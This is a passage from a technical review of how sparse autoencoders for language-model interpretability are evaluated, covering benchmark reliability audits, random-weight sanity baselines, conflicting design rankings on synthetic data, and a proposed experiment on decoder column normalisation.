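Neither score depends on the encoder, so the benchmark also computes an F1 score for how well each latent detects its matched feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both MCC and F1, despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When *SynthSAEBench* packed the features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance while their latents moved further from the true features. These SAEs appear to use chance overlaps between directions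 to improve the reconstruction.

The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised linear classifiers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain enough information to detect the features much more accurately than the SAEs do.

### Which scores follow true quality

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench measures. To measure noise, he evaluated one public SAE for Gemma-2-2b five times, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. To test validity, he trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic features and built artificial versions of probing, SCR and TPP. He then checked whether each score ranked the SAEs in the same order as MCC. A rank correlation is 1 when the orders agree and −1 when they are opposite.

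| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | Not tested separately |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Needs real text |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | Needs a real model |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
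| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

The third column gives the minimum difference between the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, that is significant at the 95% level. For TPP at 10 latents, this minimum is larger than the average score. Sparse probing scores track MCC fairly well, and using 113 datasets instead of 5 makes them far less noisy. However, they reach a ceiling with 16 latents, where almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

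SCR is noisy and, worse, can rank SAEs incorrectly. Even with 10 latents, where its correlation with MCC is respectable, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR and TPP scores at 500 latents also fell as real SAEs were trained for longer. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

The audit weakens some of the evidence on training objectives and seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary scored 0.011 lower than an ordinary SAE on SCR and 0.017 lower on TPP. Both differences are within the noise if the audit's thresholds apply to that comparison. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on SCR is too large to be evaluation noise, but SCR may not reflect quality. Their absorption results are unaffected because the audit didn't cover absorption.

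In another test, Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a public SAE, so that every latent fired as before but wrote a different latent's direction. Sparse probing and automated interpretability scores hardly changed, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. A study that changes only the decoder could therefore find no difference in sparse probing scores even if the change ruined every direction.

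Small changes in design are hard to detect with any of these measures. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL disentanglement and the large version of sparse probing with one and with five latents. On many of the remaining measures, the best variant was different for each seed.

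The thresholds in the table cover only evaluation noise, and differences between training runs come on top. For $S$ independent runs per design with standard deviation $s$, Chanin's formula for the smallest reliable difference is

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. With three runs per design this is about $2.3s$, not the $1.6s$ that he states.

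Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, so his test of validity isn't independent of the benchmark that supplies the true features. SCR's correlation with MCC at 10 latents depends on that benchmark's settings, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the synthetic data.

### Controls with frozen parts

A high score means little if a mostly random SAE can reach it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, tested whether one can. Korznikov and Galichin also led the work on OrtSAE. The paper used three baselines. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder keeps its random starting directions while the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder keeps its random vectors while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder can learn, but each direction must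 keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, at an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
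| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each measure in their headline figures. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but scores 0.17 lower on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder does well on RAVEL but scores 0.06 and 0.13 lower on probing. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly ahead in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds, a gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

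The frozen decoder is also a poor control for probing. Chanin's shuffling test shows that probing depends only on the encoder, which is fully trained in this baseline. The proper control for probing is the frozen encoder, which scores clearly lower. The pattern is similar for automated interpretability, where the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90, but only about 30% of the latents with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7.

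The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below $10^{-315}$, so almost certainly no latent can point exactly at the feature. But a latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with any direction perpendicular to that start, compared with the cosine of about 0.02 that a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has with a given feature. The baseline can therefore learn a great deal, which may explain its success on RAVEL.

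This can also affect measures of cross-seed stability. Korznikov and colleagues found that many decoder directions in a JumpReLU SAE still had a cosine near 0.8 with their initial directions after a tenth of training, by which time reconstruction had nearly levelled off. If two runs learned the same feature but each latent kept a cosine of 0.8 with its own unrelated initial direction, the two latents would have a cosine of about $0.6\times0.6=0.36$ and would count as different at a threshold of 0.7.

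Chanin's audit includes a stricter control, an SAE with random weights and the same L0 as a trained one. It scored well below the trained SAE on sparse probing (0.744 against 0.858), automated interpretability (0.694 against 0.790) and RAVEL (0.291 against 0.697). These measures therefore respond to learning, but their baseline scores are high, and even a respectable-looking probing accuracy of 0.74 can come from random weights.

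Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of evaluation methods and not of SAEs in general. They recommend a protocol for anyone who proposes a new design:

1. Train all three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new SAE. Draw the frozen decoder's directions from a distribution with the covariance of the activations, and the starting directions of the other two uniformly.
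2. Evaluate the new SAE and the baselines on every measure that supports the claim.
3. Use several seeds where possible.
4. Report the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail.

### Why two studies rank the designs differently

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on toy data with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. They gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance.

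When feature frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Explained variance was 0.71 despite the low recovery, which is less surprising given that the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all firings under this distribution.

They then ran the same four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data. Their score averages the cosine between true features and their closest learned directions.

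| Design | Score at L0 of 20 | Score at L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

The benchmark's own experiments didn't include plain TopK, so they can't contradict its first place in this comparison. They do conflict with this comparison on Matryoshka, which ranked first in the benchmark's experiments but last here.

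One likely cause is width. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, the average cosine between a feature and its closest latent can't be much above $\sqrt{4{,}096/16{,}384}=0.5$. TopK therefore couldn't have scored 0.825 at the recommended width if the average covers every feature. Korznikov and colleagues matched the width to the number of features in their own toy data, and they probably did so here too. In a full-width SAE, Matryoshka's small prefixes still hedge, while the other designs no longer need to.

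Training also differed. The benchmark's experiments used L0 values from 15 to 45, around the true value of 34, whereas 20 is too low and 100 is far too high. They also trained Matryoshka SAEs with a loss that revives dead latents within each prefix. In these experiments, dead latents were the main reason Matryoshka SAEs did poorly at low L0. Closest-match scoring, unlike MCC, can also match one latent to several features. Training plain TopK with the benchmark's recommended settings would take 15–20 minutes per SAE on one H100 and would settle much of the disagreement.

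Neither ranking necessarily applies to language models. TopK's advantage on toy data didn't carry over to Gemma, where the frozen TopK versions again came close to the trained SAE. The toy data are also unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a direction and its nearest neighbour have an absolute cosine of about 0.36, more than twice the benchmark's 0.15.

*SynthSAEBench* argues that SAE designs should at least work on synthetic data, because a design that fails when features really are linear directions is unlikely to succeed on a real network. It also reproduces several known results, such as the finding that Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct poorly. But the benchmark includes hierarchy and correlation because earlier work had linked them to SAE failures, so reproducing those failures is weaker evidence than predicting new ones would be. Nobody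 knows what number of features or amount of correlation would match a language model, and the benchmark contains no curved features.

The benchmark's most important limit for studying redundancy is that related features have unrelated directions. A child feature's direction is no closer to its parent's than to an unrelated feature's, so a cosine of 0.7 between two latents is always a fault in this benchmark. An objective that spreads directions apart might erase real overlap in a language model, but the benchmark can't penalise it for that.

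### A plan for comparing unit-norm columns with a norm-weighted penalty

The missing comparison for SAEs with an L1 penalty is between columns fixed at length 1 and free columns whose lengths enter the penalty. Both versions can reach the same lowest loss, so the experiment has to detect a difference in how training proceeds. One could run it as follows:

1. **Fix everything else.** Use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a ReLU encoder, 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens, and inputs scaled to an average length of $\sqrt d$.
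2. **Match L0 at three levels.** Aim for 50, 100 and 200. Adjust the penalty weight automatically during training, as the synthetic benchmark does, and reject any run that ends more than 5% from its target.
3. **Use three seeds.** Give both versions the same starting directions and data order for each seed, which makes 18 runs. Start the free columns at length 0.1, as Anthropic suggests, and add three runs at an L0 of 100 that start at length 1. These show whether any benefit comes from the short start.
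4. **Add the frozen controls at an L0 of 100.** One set of frozen-decoder runs serves both versions, because the two losses are identical when the columns stay at length 1. The other two baselines need separate runs for each version. With a frozen encoder and unit-norm columns, give each latent a learned gain, or it can't adjust the size of its contribution. The controls add 15 runs, for a total of 36.
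5. **Convert before measuring.** Rescale the free columns to length 1, and the encoder and its offsets to match, so that activations are comparable.
6. **Name the main outcomes in advance.** Use the share of live latents with a neighbour above a cosine of 0.7, and the absorption rate. Also record how often the aligned pairs fire together, dead latents, explained variance, probing on 113 datasets, RAVEL and the share of latents matched across seeds. Score explanations separately for dominant latents, since redundancy concentrates there.

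It makes sense to run the 18 main combinations on synthetic data first, with 4,096 latents and L0 values of 25, 35 and 45. That would take about five or six hours on one H100 and give MCC, uniqueness and F1 scores.

As an invented example, suppose that 5.4%, 6.0% and 6.6% of latents have a close neighbour in the unit-norm runs, and 4.1%, 4.4% and 4.7% in the norm-weighted runs. The standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.3, which pool to 0.47. With three runs each, the smallest reliable difference is $2.3\times0.47\approx1.1$ points. The means differ by 1.6 points, so the result passes. About one in 20 such comparisons will pass by chance, so a result should also have the same sign at all three L0 levels.

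| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Fewer close neighbours and less absorption with free columns, with no loss of explained variance | The norm-weighted penalty |
| The same advantages with unit-norm columns | The unit-norm constraint |
| No reliable difference on the main outcomes | The unit-norm constraint, because it needs no conversion after training |
| Free columns do better only when they start short | The norm-weighted penalty with a short start |
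| Better explained variance with free columns, but no gain in MCC or absorption | The norm-weighted penalty for reconstruction only |
| Fewer close neighbours, but many more dead latents | Neither, until a run with equal numbers of live latents |
| Both versions score no better than the frozen controls on a measure | Neither, since that measure can't separate them |

Saving each SAE halfway through training would help interpret a positive result. If the gap between the two versions is large at 250 million tokens and nearly gone at 500 million, the better version mainly learns faster, and the other might do just as well with more training.
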